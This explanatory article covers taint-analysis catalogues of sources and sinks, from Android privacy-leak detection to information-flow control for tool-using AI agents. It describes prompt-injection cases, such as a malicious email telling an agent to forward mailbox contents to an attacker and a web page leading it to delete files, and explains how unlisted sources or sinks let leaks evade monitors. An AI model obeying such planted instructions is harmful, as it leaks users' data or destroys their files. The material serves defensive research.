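# Where source and sink catalogues for tool-using agents come from

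## What are sources, sinks and the catalogues that list them?

Taint analysis is a computer security technique for tracking data of interest through a program or a running system. The analysis marks the data where it enters, spreads the mark to everything computed from it, and raises an alert if marked data reaches a place where it could do harm. A source is a method or tool whose output brings data of interest into the program. A sink is a method or tool through which data leaves the system or causes an effect that matters for security. A function's syntax doesn't show whether it is a source or a sink, so somebody has to supply a list of both in advance, called a catalogue, along with any labels the analysis needs.

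Android researchers drew up catalogues for phone apps in the early 2010s, when they were building tools to find apps that leaked their users' data. Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model reads files, searches the web and sends messages, now need catalogues too. *A Machine-learning Approach for Classifying and Categorizing Android Sources and Sinks* (Rasthofer, Arzt and Bodden, 2014) explained that tracking, however good, can give guarantees only if the catalogue is complete, because a malicious app can fetch data unnoticed through a source that isn't listed.

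### From a device identifier to a text message

An Android app can call `getDeviceId()`, which returns the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset. Suppose the app stores the result in a variable `id`, builds the string `msg = "user " + id`, and passes `msg` to `sendTextMessage()`. If the catalogue lists `getDeviceId()` as a source, the analysis marks `id` as tainted. Any value computed from a tainted value is also marked as tainted, so `msg` is too. When `msg` reaches `sendTextMessage()`, which the catalogue lists as a sink, the analysis reports a leak. Samhi, Kober and colleagues (2023) describe the same steps with the related method `getImei()` in *Negative Results of Fusing Code and Documentation*.

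A static analysis applies these rules to the program's code without running it, and a dynamic analysis applies them while the program runs. Both need the catalogue to list the source and the sink. If the source is missing, the analysis never marks `id`, and if only the sink is missing, it marks `id` but doesn't check the text message that the mark reaches.

### From a private document to an outgoing email

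*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent works. The application sends the language model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies either with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. The application runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The application decides whether to execute each call the model requests, and a taint check belongs at that point.

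Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), an application lists a server's tools with a `tools/list` request and runs one with `tools/call`. Each tool has a name, a description, a schema for its inputs and, optionally, annotations about its behaviour, which applications must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. The set of tools may change over time, so an agent may meet tools that did not exist when its catalogue was written. An Android release, by contrast, has a fixed set of methods, with some 110,000 public ones in version 4.2. MCP is widely used, and the project that maintains it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main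 software kits in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Now suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. The agent calls a tool that reads the document, and the application marks the returned text as private. The model writes a summary and requests a call to `send_email`, with the summary in the body and an outside address as recipient. The application detects private data in the arguments of a sink and, depending on its policy, can block the call or ask the user.

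The middle of this path is harder to follow than on the phone, because the summary may share hardly a phrase with the contract. One answer is to assume the worst. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give any text the model generates the combined label of everything that went into it. If z derives from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

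where ℓ is the label and ⊔ picks the least restrictive label that is still at least as strict as both. When a label is a set of permitted readers, ⊔ is the intersection: if A, B and C may read x, and B, C and D may read y, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for evidence instead. Their system, NeuroTaint, compares the meaning of the source's output with the arguments of the later call. Where it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the call would still have happened had the source returned something neutral.

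The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats systems that track marked data as extensions of information-flow control, a field dating from the 1970s. These systems differ in how they spread marks, but all of them need an initial mark, which comes from the catalogue. Kolluri and colleagues accordingly state that their guarantee holds when the labels on the data and the policies on the tools are right.

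### Two questions and four roles

A catalogue for agents can be used to check confidentiality, meaning whether private data gets out, and integrity, meaning whether untrusted content steers an action. Checking confidentiality requires a list of private sources, which return confidential data, and external sinks, which can carry data to someone outside the trusted setting. Checking integrity requires a list of untrusted sources, whose output an attacker may have written, and consequential sinks, which change something, for instance by deleting a file, making a payment or running code.

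Some tools fall under both questions. Costa and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One malicious email contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The mail-reading tool is a private source because the mailbox is confidential, and an untrusted source because anyone can send mail to it. Sending mail can carry data outside and is also an action taken in the user's name.

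Other tools fall under only one, and the lists differ on these. A search of a corporate database returns data that is confidential but trusted. A web search returns public data that an attacker may have written, and the query goes to an outside party, so the tool is both an untrusted source and an external sink. Deleting a local file is consequential but sends no data anywhere.

A hidden instruction in a web page can lead an agent to delete the user's files. A catalogue of private sources and external sinks yields no alert, because it lists web search only as a sink and doesn't list the deletion tool. An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved, by misreading its task and pasting the result of a database search into a web query. A catalogue of untrusted sources and consequential sinks misses this leak, because the database is trusted and the web search changes nothing.

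Working systems already keep the lists separate. Kolluri and colleagues use two policies. "Trusted action" permits a call only if the decision to make it, and any argument that needs to be trusted, came from a context free of untrusted data. "Permitted flow" lets a call send data out only if every recipient may read that data. Consequential tools must satisfy trusted action, while tools that send data out may satisfy either policy. The contract summary could therefore go to the outside address if nothing untrusted had entered the conversation, on the reasoning that the request came from the user and not an attacker.

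Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, the documentation of a scanner for MCP servers, uses four similar labels and combines them into two attack patterns. A data leak requires an untrusted-content tool, a private-data tool and a public sink. The attacker's text arrives through the first and gets the agent to fetch data with the second and send it out through the third. A destructive attack requires only an untrusted-content tool and a destructive tool. The reference notes that a single tool may have several of these roles, so a catalogue entry has to allow multiple labels.

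### Three published definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what the words "source" and "sink" cover, and the differences follow from the question each group had in mind.

Rasthofer and colleagues defined sources and sinks for SuSi, a machine-learned classifier of Android methods. Their definitions start from resource methods, which read from or write to a shared resource such as the file system, the phone's hardware or the network. A source is a call to such a method that returns a non-constant value to the app. A sink is a call that takes at least one non-constant value from the app and writes it to the resource. Neither definition depends on whether the data is private. SuSi sorts sources into categories such as location or contacts in a later step, and privacy tools can ignore the sources that fit no category.

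Samhi and colleagues, who built a later classifier called CoDoC, define a "sensitive source" as a function that returns private data. They count four kinds of data as private: data that identifies the user or the device, personal material such as photographs and messages, information about other people such as contacts, and readings from the phone's sensors. They define a sink as any function that sends data out of the app's memory, whether or not the data is sensitive, because the origin of the data determines whether a leak has occurred.

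Cai and colleagues define a source as any tool "whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content", and a sink as any tool that may have a security-relevant effect when invoked. Their attacker can publish web pages, send emails and insert entries into shared databases. Their definition of a source does not mention confidential data, but in one of their examples a confidential revenue forecast passes from an agent's memory into a report.

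The table applies each definition to four functions. When a function falls outside the setting a definition was written for, the classification extends that definition by analogy.

| Function | Rasthofer and colleagues | Samhi and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `getDeviceId()`, returns the IMEI | source | sensitive source | not a source, since the attacker cannot write the IMEI |
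| `web_search`, queries the public web | source and sink | sink only | source |
| `reboot()`, restarts the phone | neither | unclear, since only a mode flag leaves the app | sink |
| `sendTextMessage()`, sends a text | sink | sink | sink |

The device identifier and the web search change places between the second and third definitions, so a list built for phone privacy cannot be reused unchanged for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content take over an agent. Rasthofer and colleagues exclude the `reboot()` method because it accepts only a code from a fixed set, so no information of interest escapes through it. Anyone worried about what an agent might do to a machine would include it.

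SuSi also places every method in exactly one class. A few Android methods, such as some that exchange data over short-range radio, are both sources and sinks, but they were too rare to justify a separate class. Agent tools are often both, as web search and email are.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how good a catalogue is. Precision is the share of listed entries that belong on the list. Recall, or coverage, is the share of entries that belong on the list and are on it. With TP for correct entries, FP for wrong entries and FN for missing ones:

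precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose an agent can call 50 tools that return private data, and its catalogue lists 60 tools as private sources, 45 of them correctly. The catalogue's precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%.

Low precision produces false alarms. Samhi and colleagues give the example of an app that creates the fraction 7/4, takes its integer value and sends the result by text message. SuSi lists the integer conversion as a source, so an analysis using that list reports a leak even though the app sends no private data. In an agent, a wrong entry can cause a needless request for approval or a blocked task. Low recall is harder to notice because a missing entry produces no alarm.

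Recall also depends on how a source is defined. An Android app can obtain its location by registering a function that the system calls with raw GPS records. Rasthofer and colleagues acknowledge that this falls outside SuSi's definition of a source, because the data arrives as a parameter rather than a return value. A catalogue could have perfect recall by that definition and still omit this way of obtaining location.

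### Why gaps multiply

An analysis finds a flow only if the catalogue contains both the source and the sink. With 90% of the sources and 80% of the sinks, the expected share of flows is

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72,

so more than a quarter go unseen. In one test SuSi reached a recall of 92.3% for sources and 82.2% for sinks, which by the same arithmetic gives about 76% of flows. A rule that needs three correct labels does worse. For the data-leak pattern of Invariant Labs, recall of 90% for each kind of source and 80% for sinks leaves about 65%.

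The calculation assumes that whether a flow's source is listed is independent of whether its sink is, and that flows are spread evenly over the entries. Dropping only the independence assumption changes the result little. If 90% of flows start at a listed source and 80% end at a listed sink, then between 70% and 80% have both. The share is 70% if no flow has both ends unlisted, and 80% if every flow with an unlisted source also has an unlisted sink.

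Uneven flows can change the result far more. Samhi and colleagues ran a taint analysis with CoDoC's list on 500 popular apps, and a single listed source, a routine string operation, accounted for 72% of all reported flows. That entry was a mistake, so the figure measures alarms, not real leaks, but it shows how much one catalogue entry can affect the results. If one of ten genuine sources carried 72% of the flows and the other nine shared the rest equally, a catalogue listing nine of the ten would have 90% recall whichever one it missed. With 80% of sinks covered, it would find about 78% of flows if the missing source were a minor one, and about 22% if it were the busy one.

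Attackers break both assumptions because they choose which sources and sinks to use. Rasthofer and colleagues wrote a demonstration app that reads the identifiers of the nearest mobile-phone mast, which reveal the user's approximate location, and saves them to a file that any other app can open. They deliberately picked less common methods for both reading and writing. Average recall offers little reassurance against such an app, because one unlisted source or sink is enough to hide the leak.

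## How much did hand-written Android lists miss?

The first tools that searched Android apps for privacy leaks used short catalogues that their developers had mostly compiled by hand. Researchers compared those catalogues with the methods that malware called and found common ways of reading private data that none of the tested tools listed. A later benchmark measured how many more leaks the same tools found with better catalogues.

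### Where the early lists came from

The choice of entries is best documented for TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that tracks private data while apps run. According to Enck (2014), TaintDroid's developers worked out where apps obtain each kind of private information on a phone. They marked location and motion readings in the two system services that distribute them, and camera and microphone recordings in both the memory buffers and the files that carry them. They also marked query results from the address book, text messages and browser bookmarks, along with the phone number, the IMEI and the SIM card's serial number. Their sink was the network, which they checked where Android's Java libraries pass data to the native networking code.

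The developers tested 30 apps in 2010, and in 2012 they tested newer versions of the 18 that were still available and still ran. Sources they had added or improved since the first test revealed two more possible violations. A quotations app sent the list of installed apps to AppLovin, an advertising company. The to-do app Astrid sent address-book entries to an analytics server, apparently by accident, when a task name included a contact.

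Rasthofer and colleagues surveyed other tools' source and sink lists for their 2014 paper on SuSi. Most of the tools were not public, so they estimated the coverage of those tools' lists from published descriptions. The static analyser SCanDroid (Fuchs, Chaudhuri and Foster, 2009) was available, and its list appeared to be hand-picked. The developers of DeD, a tool that turns an app's code back into Java, had published rules for the commercial analyser Fortify SCA, with about 100 sources and 35 sinks. CHEX's developers had collected its 180 sources and sinks by a partly automatic method that their paper did not explain. LeakMiner started from a permission map, a table of the methods that an app needs a particular permission to call.

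DeD's 135 entries covered 0.12% of the roughly 110,000 public methods in Android 4.2, and CHEX's 180 covered 0.16%. These percentages show how much would have remained to check, but they don't prove that the lists were incomplete, because most methods neither fetch private data nor send anything out. Checking all 110,000 methods at one a minute would take a person about 46 working weeks, and each Android release added more. When Rasthofer and colleagues ran SuSi on releases from Android 1.6 to 4.3, the number of location sources jumped at three points, after major changes to Android's location functions.

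### Which methods malware called

To find out whether the gaps mattered, Rasthofer and colleagues examined about 11,000 malware samples from the VirusShare collection. The samples called more than 900 different source methods and more than 500 sink methods. DeD's rules had only enough entries to cover about a ninth of those sources and a fourteenth of those sinks.

Both totals need some caution because SuSi's own classifier decided what counted as a source or a sink, and later research found many false entries in its output. A call to a source also doesn't prove a leak, since the app may use the data only on the phone. Rasthofer and colleagues therefore inspected some samples by hand and confirmed that these apps sent the values they had read to remote web servers. This shows that real malware leaked data through unlisted methods, but they did not report how many samples they inspected or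 how many leaks the existing tools missed across the whole collection.

They then checked whether three tools covered the 15 source methods and 3 sink methods that the malware used most often. The table groups the results by type of data or action.

| Methods | Data or action | TaintDroid | SCanDroid | DeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `getLongitude()`, `getLatitude()` | precise location | yes | yes | yes |
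| `getDeviceId()`, `getSubscriberId()`, `getLine1Number()`, `getSimSerialNumber()` | identifiers of the phone, subscriber and SIM card | yes | no | yes |
| `getAllBookmarks()` | browser bookmarks | yes | no | no |
| `getCid()`, `getLac()` | nearest phone mast | no | no | no |
| `getAddress()`, `getMacAddress()` | Bluetooth and Wi-Fi hardware addresses | no | no | no |
| `getSSID()` | name of the Wi-Fi network | no | no | no |
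| `getAccounts()` | accounts on the phone | no | no | no |
| `getCountry()`, `getTimeZone()` | country setting and time zone | no | no | no |
| `sendTextMessage()` | sink: text message | yes | yes | yes |
| `Log.d()` | sink: debugging log | no | no | yes |
| `openConnection()` | sink: web connection | yes | no | no |

Eight of the 15 sources were missing from all three tools' lists. TaintDroid covered seven, DeD six and SCanDroid two. Some omissions are debatable, since a developer might reasonably decide that a time zone isn't private. Omitting the Wi-Fi hardware address is a clearer failure, because the address uniquely identifies a phone, much as the IMEI does. None of the tools covered the list of the user's accounts either.

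Gaps in the source and sink lists compound here too, because a tool detects a leak only if it lists both the source and the sink. Fifteen sources and three sinks make 45 possible pairs, of which TaintDroid covered 14, DeD 12 and SCanDroid 2. DeD's rules included the IMEI but not `openConnection()`, so an app could read the IMEI and send it out through `openConnection()` undetected.

For SCanDroid and DeD, Rasthofer and colleagues could look the methods up in the lists. TaintDroid places its marks in lower-level system methods, so its list does not name the methods that apps call. The researchers therefore wrote a separate test app for every method in the table. To test a source, the app read the data and sent it over the network, which TaintDroid was known to treat as a sink. To test a sink, the app sent out the result of `getLongitude()`, a known source. Because TaintDroid already recognised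 one end of each flow, a missing alert indicated that it did not recognise the method being tested.

According to Paderborn University's *SuSi* page, the device identifier can be read through several methods besides `getDeviceId()`, including one inside the phone's preinstalled email app. Rasthofer and colleagues looked for malware that obtained personal data through such internal methods and found none. They also found no samples that used obscure sinks, but they expected both techniques to spread as tools began to catch the easier cases.

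### The phone-mast leak

The demonstration app that leaks the nearest phone mast works as follows:

1. The app asks Android for the current cell location, then calls `getCid()` for the mast's cell number and `getLac()` for its area code.
2. It compares the two numbers with those of a known mast in Berlin. A real attacker would look them up in a larger database.
3. It builds a string from both numbers and the result of the comparison.
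4. It writes the string to a file with `FileUtils.stringToFile()`, a system function that the standard developer kit omits but that works on an ordinary phone.
5. It changes the file's access rights with the command `chmod 666`, so that any other app can read it.

Rasthofer and colleagues ran Fortify SCA, SCanDroid, IBM AppScan and TaintDroid on the app, and none reported the leak. The data is easy to track because the string contains the two numbers themselves, so a basic taint rule would carry a mark from them to the file. The comparison is harder to track because, according to Enck, TaintDroid does not mark the result of a comparison. Even with a complete catalogue, it could have missed an app that saved only the answer "in Berlin".

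The missing sources are enough to explain why at least TaintDroid and SCanDroid failed, since neither covered `getCid()` or `getLac()`. Both methods were among the location sources that malware called most often, partly because Google's geolocation service needs their results. The sink was less typical of malware at the time. Rasthofer and colleagues did not report rerunning the four tools with the missing methods added, a test that would have separated the effect of the lists from the effect of the tracking.

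### Why permissions were a poor shortcut

Android's permission system already seemed to identify sensitive methods. *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) explains that developers must declare which sensitive resources an app will use, the user agrees when installing it, and the system enforces that agreement. A map of the methods that require a permission might serve as a ready-made catalogue. LeakMiner used such a map after removing the methods that ordinary apps may not call.

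Some sources need no permission. `getNetworkOperatorName()` returns the name of the user's mobile carrier to any app. Arzt, Rasthofer and Bodden (2013) suggest in *SuSi* that an app could use it to target advertisements at people a rival carrier wants to win over. Other unprotected methods return the SIM card's operator and country. Rasthofer and colleagues found that malware called such methods frequently, and confirmed by manual analysis that it sent the results to web servers. An analysis that relies only on the permission map cannot report a leak of the carrier's name, though the name may be less sensitive than a location.

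A permission map also includes many methods that don't belong in a catalogue. A method may need a permission for some internal step without returning private data or sending anything out. Rasthofer and colleagues labelled 779 methods drawn at random from about 12,600 in PScout's map, and judged 13% to be sources, 22% sinks and 65% neither. If the sample is representative, a catalogue made of the entire map would have about 35% precision.

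The permission maps missed even some protected methods. PScout and the other available maps left out permissions that Android enforces in native code, such as the Internet permission. Permissions also added little when combined with other evidence. SuSi's classifier had an average precision and recall of 92.8% without permissions and 91.9% with them.

### Marking too much

TaintDroid also marked harmless data as sensitive. Rasthofer and colleagues found that it marked the result of every method in `TelephonyManager`, the class that gives apps access to phone and SIM information. These methods include `toString()`, which returns a label for an object in memory and reveals nothing about the user.

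A correct entry can cause the same trouble if the tracking is coarse. The IMSI, a number that identifies a mobile subscriber, begins with codes for the country and the network. Android uses these codes as settings when it passes other data between apps. TaintDroid normally kept one mark for each message, so when a message contained the codes, it marked every value that an app read from that message as private. Enck calls the result an "explosion of tainted information".

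The developers switched off the IMSI source for their experiments. They still found two apps that sent the IMSI to their servers, but only because the same messages contained the phone number and the SIM serial number, which TaintDroid did track. TaintDroid would have missed an app that sent the IMSI alone. The developers also built a version that tracked individual bytes within a message. In a test that only exchanged messages, this version was 50% to 475% slower than unmodified Android, compared with 35% to 230% for the usual version.

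Agent developers face a similar choice when a tracker gives generated text the combined label of everything in the model's context, as Kolluri and colleagues' tracker does. One broadly labelled source can then make most of the agent's output private, which may tempt a developer to remove that source from the catalogue.

### The same analysers with different lists

The comparisons so far count missing methods. To measure how many leaks an analyser misses because of a poor list, researchers need to run it on apps with known leaks and change only the list. *TaintBench* (Luo, Pauck and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment. Its benchmark, Android TaintBench, is unrelated to a 2026 benchmark of agent runs also called TaintBench.

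Luo and colleagues started with 344 malware apps from a public collection and kept the 39 that came with a description of their behaviour, had readable code and contained identifiable flows. Two inspectors read each app's code together and recorded its leaks, and a third checked their work. This produced 149 flows. Luo and colleagues then gave two analysers, FlowDroid and Amandroid, the sources and sinks from those flows, and checked by hand what else the analysers reported. This added 46 false flows and 54 genuine ones, bringing the genuine total to 203. The scoring software could not tell some similar flows apart, so it scored the analysers on 186 genuine flows.

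Each analyser first ran with the list its developers supplied. It then ran with a list of all the sources and sinks in the benchmark's documented flows, and finally with a separate list for each app, containing only that app's sources and sinks. The table gives the number of genuine flows each analyser found in each run, and its recall.

| Analyser | Default list | One list for the benchmark | Separate list for each app |
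|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDroid, 2017 | 26 (14%) | 84 (45%) | 102 (55%) |
| FlowDroid, 2019 | 16 (9%) | 41 (22%) | 43 (23%) |
| Amandroid, 2017 | 2 (1%) | 31 (17%) | 31 (17%) |
| Amandroid, 2018 | 5 (3%) | 6 (3%) | 6 (3%) |

The 2017 version of FlowDroid found more than three times as many flows with the benchmark's list as with its own default list. The default list held 89 sources and 133 sinks, but included only 12 of the benchmark's 44 sources and 8 of its 44 sinks. Multiplying those shares (12/44 × 8/44) gives an expected coverage of about 5% of flows. FlowDroid found 14% with the default list, probably because the familiar methods on it are involved in a disproportionate number of leaks. Switching to the benchmark's list raised the number of false flows from 0 to 10, which left precision on the benchmark at 89%.

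Better lists solved only part of the problem. The 2017 FlowDroid missed 160 of the 186 flows with its default list and 102 with the benchmark's list. The benchmark's list included every source and sink, so faults in the tracking must account for the remaining misses. Luo and colleagues found that FlowDroid's map of function calls often left out the places where an app used a source or sink. The newer Amandroid gained almost nothing from a better list and timed out on 11 of the 39 apps.

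The benchmark built by Luo and colleagues favours the tailored lists, because 54 of its flows were added after an analyser found them using such a list. At the extreme, FlowDroid would have found all 54 only with the tailored lists. Excluding them would then cut its gain from the benchmark's list from 58 flows to 4, and its gain from the separate lists from 76 to 22. The true bias is probably smaller, since the default lists may have caught some of the added flows too. FlowDroid therefore still finds more flows with the tailored lists, but the size of the gain is less certain. The benchmark's 186 flows also don't include every leak in these apps, and none of the apps has deliberately obscured code.

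Tests on artificial apps had given little sign of the problem. On DroidBench, a widely used set of small programs written for testing analysers, using a tailored list instead of the default raised the recall of the 2017 version of FlowDroid only from 55% to 59%.

Removing irrelevant entries also helped. FlowDroid's 2017 version found 18 more flows with the separate lists than with the single list for the whole benchmark, even though the single list contained every source and sink it needed. Luo and colleagues traced one such loss in the 2019 version, where data passed through one listed sink on its way to another and FlowDroid reported only the flow to the first. They suspect that FlowDroid stops following data once it reaches a sink, which would let an unnecessary entry hide a real leak further along the path.

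## How did a classifier learn sources and sinks from labelled examples?

Rasthofer and colleagues labelled 779 Android 4.2 methods by hand and trained SuSi to label the rest. SuSi uses supervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in labelled examples and applies those patterns to new cases. On a laptop, SuSi took about 26 minutes to divide the methods into sources, sinks and neither, and about nine minutes more to sort the sources and sinks by kind, such as contacts or network.

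### The training examples

Rasthofer and colleagues sampled the 779 methods from PScout's permission map because it listed the permissions each method needs, and they wanted to test whether permissions helped identify sources and sinks. The sample included about 100 sources and 170 sinks. It made up 0.7% of Android's application programming interface (API), the set of methods that the system offers to apps.

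SuSi also needs the code inside each method. Arzt and colleagues explain in the tool's instructions that the standard developer kit lacks this code and has only empty versions of the methods, which raise an error when an app calls them. Rasthofer and colleagues took the code from a Galaxy Nexus phone, including its preinstalled apps.

Arzt and colleagues' 2013 report on SuSi describes a filter that runs before the classifier and removes private methods, everything in private classes, and methods with no code of their own. An app can reach private methods only through reflection, a way of looking up and calling code while the app runs, and the static analysers of the time could not follow such calls. The filter cut PScout's 12,600 methods to 6,700. It also meant that malware using reflection could call sources that SuSi had never considered.

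Rasthofer and colleagues gained some extra labels from the way Java classes inherit methods. If class `B` extends class `A` without replacing the method `foo()`, calling `B.foo()` runs the same code as calling `A.foo()`, so SuSi copies the label of either method to the other. If `B` has its own version of `foo()`, SuSi copies nothing, because the new code may behave differently. Copying labels this way produced 305 labels among the 12,600 methods and another 14 in the rest of the API.

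### What the features measure

SuSi describes each method by 144 features. Each feature is true or false of the method, or "not supported" if SuSi can't evaluate it, for example because the relevant code is missing. Most features are variants of a few templates. "The name starts with `get`" and "the name starts with `put`" are separate features from the same template.

| Family | Example | What it suggests |
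|---|---|---|
| Method name | starts with `get` | source |
| Presence of parameters | takes at least one input | sink |
| Return type | returns a database cursor | source |
| Parameter type | takes a type from Java's input and output package | source or sink |
| Interface parameter | takes an interface, as methods that register callbacks often do | neither |
| Method modifiers | is static | usually neither |
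| Class modifiers | belongs to a protected class | usually neither |
| Class name | contains `Manager` | depends on the word |
| Data flow to the return value | returns the result of a `read` call | source |
| Data flow to a named call | passes a parameter to an `update` call | sink |
| Data flow to an abstract method | passes a parameter to a method whose code lies elsewhere | sink |
| Required permission | needs a particular permission | depends on the permission |

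Rasthofer and colleagues think these features work because Android's developers follow a regular coding style and reuse parts of one method when writing another. Features based on method names were among those most closely associated with sources and sinks, but a name alone was not enough to classify a method. Many methods that start with `get` are not sources, and some sources have names that don't start with `get`.

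None of the families measures whether data is private. SuSi also ignores the documentation, as Samhi and colleagues note, so documenting that a method returns the user's phone number does not change the result.

### Following data inside a method

Without the data-flow features, neither precision nor recall rose above about 60%. Rasthofer and colleagues first tried a precise analysis that followed data between methods, but it was too slow for the whole API. They replaced it with a rough taint analysis that looks at one method at a time.

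To test whether a method might be a source, the analysis marks the results of calls whose names start with words such as `get` or `read`, and checks whether a mark reaches the method's return value. To test for a sink, it marks the method's parameters and checks whether a mark reaches a call with a suggestive name or a call to an abstract method. Android often sends commands to the phone's hardware through abstract classes, which is why they count as evidence of a sink. The marks spread by five rules:

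1. Assigning a marked value to a variable marks the variable.
2. Passing a marked value to a known transformer method marks the method's result.
3. Passing a marked value to a known writer method marks the object that does the writing.
4. Calling a method on a marked object gives a marked result.
5. Storing a marked value in one field of an object marks the entire object, and storing it in an array marks the entire array.

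The analysis applies the rules repeatedly until it finds a connection or no new marks appear, usually within three passes. The last rule would cause many false alarms in an ordinary leak detector, but SuSi can tolerate some errors because each result is only one of 144 features.

This small taint analysis needs its own sources and sinks, which it identifies by the names of the methods called, so even the data-flow features depend partly on how methods are named. Rasthofer and colleagues proposed a way to reduce that dependence but left it for later work. SuSi would make an initial list without the data-flow features, use that list in place of the names, and repeat the process until the list stopped changing.

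### A source and a sink, feature by feature

The method `getDeviceId()`, which returns a phone's IMEI, has several features that together suggest it is a source. It is public, its name starts with `get`, it takes no parameters and it returns text. Without error handling, its body in Android 4.2 is one line, `return getSubscriberInfo().getDeviceId()`, which connects to a phone service and requests the identifier. The analysis marks the result of `getSubscriberInfo()` because of that method's name. By rule 4, calling `getDeviceId()` on the marked object gives a marked result. The outer method returns that result, so the feature for data flow to the return value is true.

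By contrast, `sendTextMessage()` looks like a sink. It takes several parameters, including the recipient's number and the text, and returns nothing, which almost rules it out as a source. Its body checks that the number and text are not empty, then passes them to `sendText()`, a method on an interface to the phone's messaging service. The analysis marks the parameters and finds that they reach `sendText()`. Methods declared in an interface are abstract, so the feature for data flow to an abstract method is true.

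A harmless method can match `getDeviceId()` on most of these points. For example, a method that returns a window's width may also have a name starting with `get`, take no parameters and return the result of another `get` call. Samhi and colleagues later found that SuSi had listed a method dealing with the position of scroll indicators as a source of text-message data.

### From features to a label

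To combine the features, Rasthofer and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary. If the vector **x** holds a method's feature values, the algorithm learns a weight for each feature, collected in the vector **w**, and a constant b. It then calculates

f(**x**) = **w** · **x** + b

and assigns the method to one side of the boundary if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative.

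Suppose the algorithm is separating sources from all other methods. With invented weights, a name starting with `get` adds 1, data flow to the return value adds 2, returning nothing subtracts 3, and b is −2. `getDeviceId()` then scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so it is classified as a source. A `get` method without the data flow scores 1 − 2 = −1, and `sendTextMessage()`, which returns nothing, scores −3 − 2 = −5, so neither is classified as a source.

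SuSi has three classes, but a single boundary separates only two groups, so SuSi first tests whether a method belongs to one particular class. If it doesn't, SuSi runs a second test to choose between the other two.

Rasthofer and colleagues compared the support vector machine with J48, a decision tree that applies a sequence of rules, and with Naive Bayes, which estimates the probability of each class. The table gives average recall and precision in percent, including for sorting sources and sinks into categories.

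| Algorithm | Source, sink or neither | Source categories | Sink categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 92.3 / 92.3 | 88.8 / 89.7 | 88.4 / 90.4 |
| J48 | 89.5 / 89.4 | 81.0 / 81.6 | 80.2 / 77.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 86.9 / 87.1 | 61.5 / 61.7 | 46.6 / 36.1 |

A decision tree handles a rule of thumb badly when the rule has many exceptions. It would tend to label every `get` method a source and consider other features only for methods with different names. A support vector machine can weigh the name against other features. But the choice of algorithm changed the basic classification results by only about five points, far less than adding the data-flow features did.

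### Sorting sources and sinks by kind

In a second pass, SuSi sorts its sources into 12 categories: account, Bluetooth, browser, calendar, contact, database, file, network, NFC (short-range radio), settings, synchronisation and unique identifier. It sorts its sinks into 15, including audio, log, text messages and internet calls. Methods that fit none of these go into an extra "no category" class. According to Arzt and colleagues, an analyst interested only in location data sent over the network can select just those two groups, which makes the analysis much faster.

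The second pass uses another set of features and its own hand-labelled examples, which cover about 0.4% of the API. The features are class names, the methods the code calls directly, the types that appear in its body, and the types of its parameters and return value. Data flow doesn't help, because code that reads a contact looks much like code that reads a calendar entry. Rasthofer and colleagues left out permissions as well, since a backup method may need permission to read many kinds of data without giving any of it to the app.

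The 2013 version had 14 source and 17 sink categories. Rasthofer and colleagues later removed images from the sources, email from the sinks and location from both, explaining that they had dropped categories that were empty or nearly empty. Their paper still counts location sources by Android version and refers to a location category, so its list of categories doesn't quite match its results. The category scores in its comparison of algorithms match those in the 2013 report, so they appear to describe the larger set of categories.

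With the reduced set, average recall was 88.7% and precision 89.6% for source categories, compared with 85.7% and 88.0% for sink categories. SuSi did much worse on some categories, recognising only half of the database sources and half of the browser sinks. Rasthofer and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a lack of examples in the smaller categories.

The mistakes matter because a privacy tool that ignored the "no category" class would discard some sources of private data that SuSi had correctly found. That class had a precision of 62.9%, so more than a third of the sources in it belonged in a named category. Besides the browser category, nine of the 12 named source categories had a precision that rounded to 100%, so almost none of the methods in them were misplaced.

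The category scores may also be somewhat too high. When SuSi's answer differed from the label and both seemed reasonable, Rasthofer and colleagues changed the label. For instance, the method that sets a phone's outgoing number could belong under settings or unique identifiers. Accepting either answer is sensible for such a method, but people who had not seen SuSi's answers might have recorded more errors.

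### Results on the labelled methods

Rasthofer and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to estimate how well SuSi would label new methods. They randomly divided the labelled methods into ten equal groups, trained SuSi on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. The table gives recall and precision in percent.

| Class | With permissions | Without permissions | Without permissions, with copied labels |
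|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 92.3 / 89.7 | 90.5 / 91.3 | 89.6 / 88.0 |
| Sinks | 82.2 / 87.2 | 86.0 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 90.8 |
| Neither | 94.8 / 93.7 | 95.2 / 94.4 | 95.2 / 93.6 |
| Weighted average | 91.9 / 91.9 | 92.8 / 92.8 | 92.3 / 92.3 |

Sinks were the hardest class to identify. With permission features, SuSi missed about 30 of the roughly 170 sinks, compared with about 8 of the 100 sources. Removing those features raised recall for sinks by almost four percentage points and lowered it for sources by about two. Rasthofer and colleagues had to leave them out of their final run anyway, because no available permission map covered the complete API.

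The weighted averages make the results look better than the scores for sinks alone, because 65% of the methods are neither sources nor sinks. A program that labelled every method "neither" would have a weighted average recall of 65% without finding a single source or sink.

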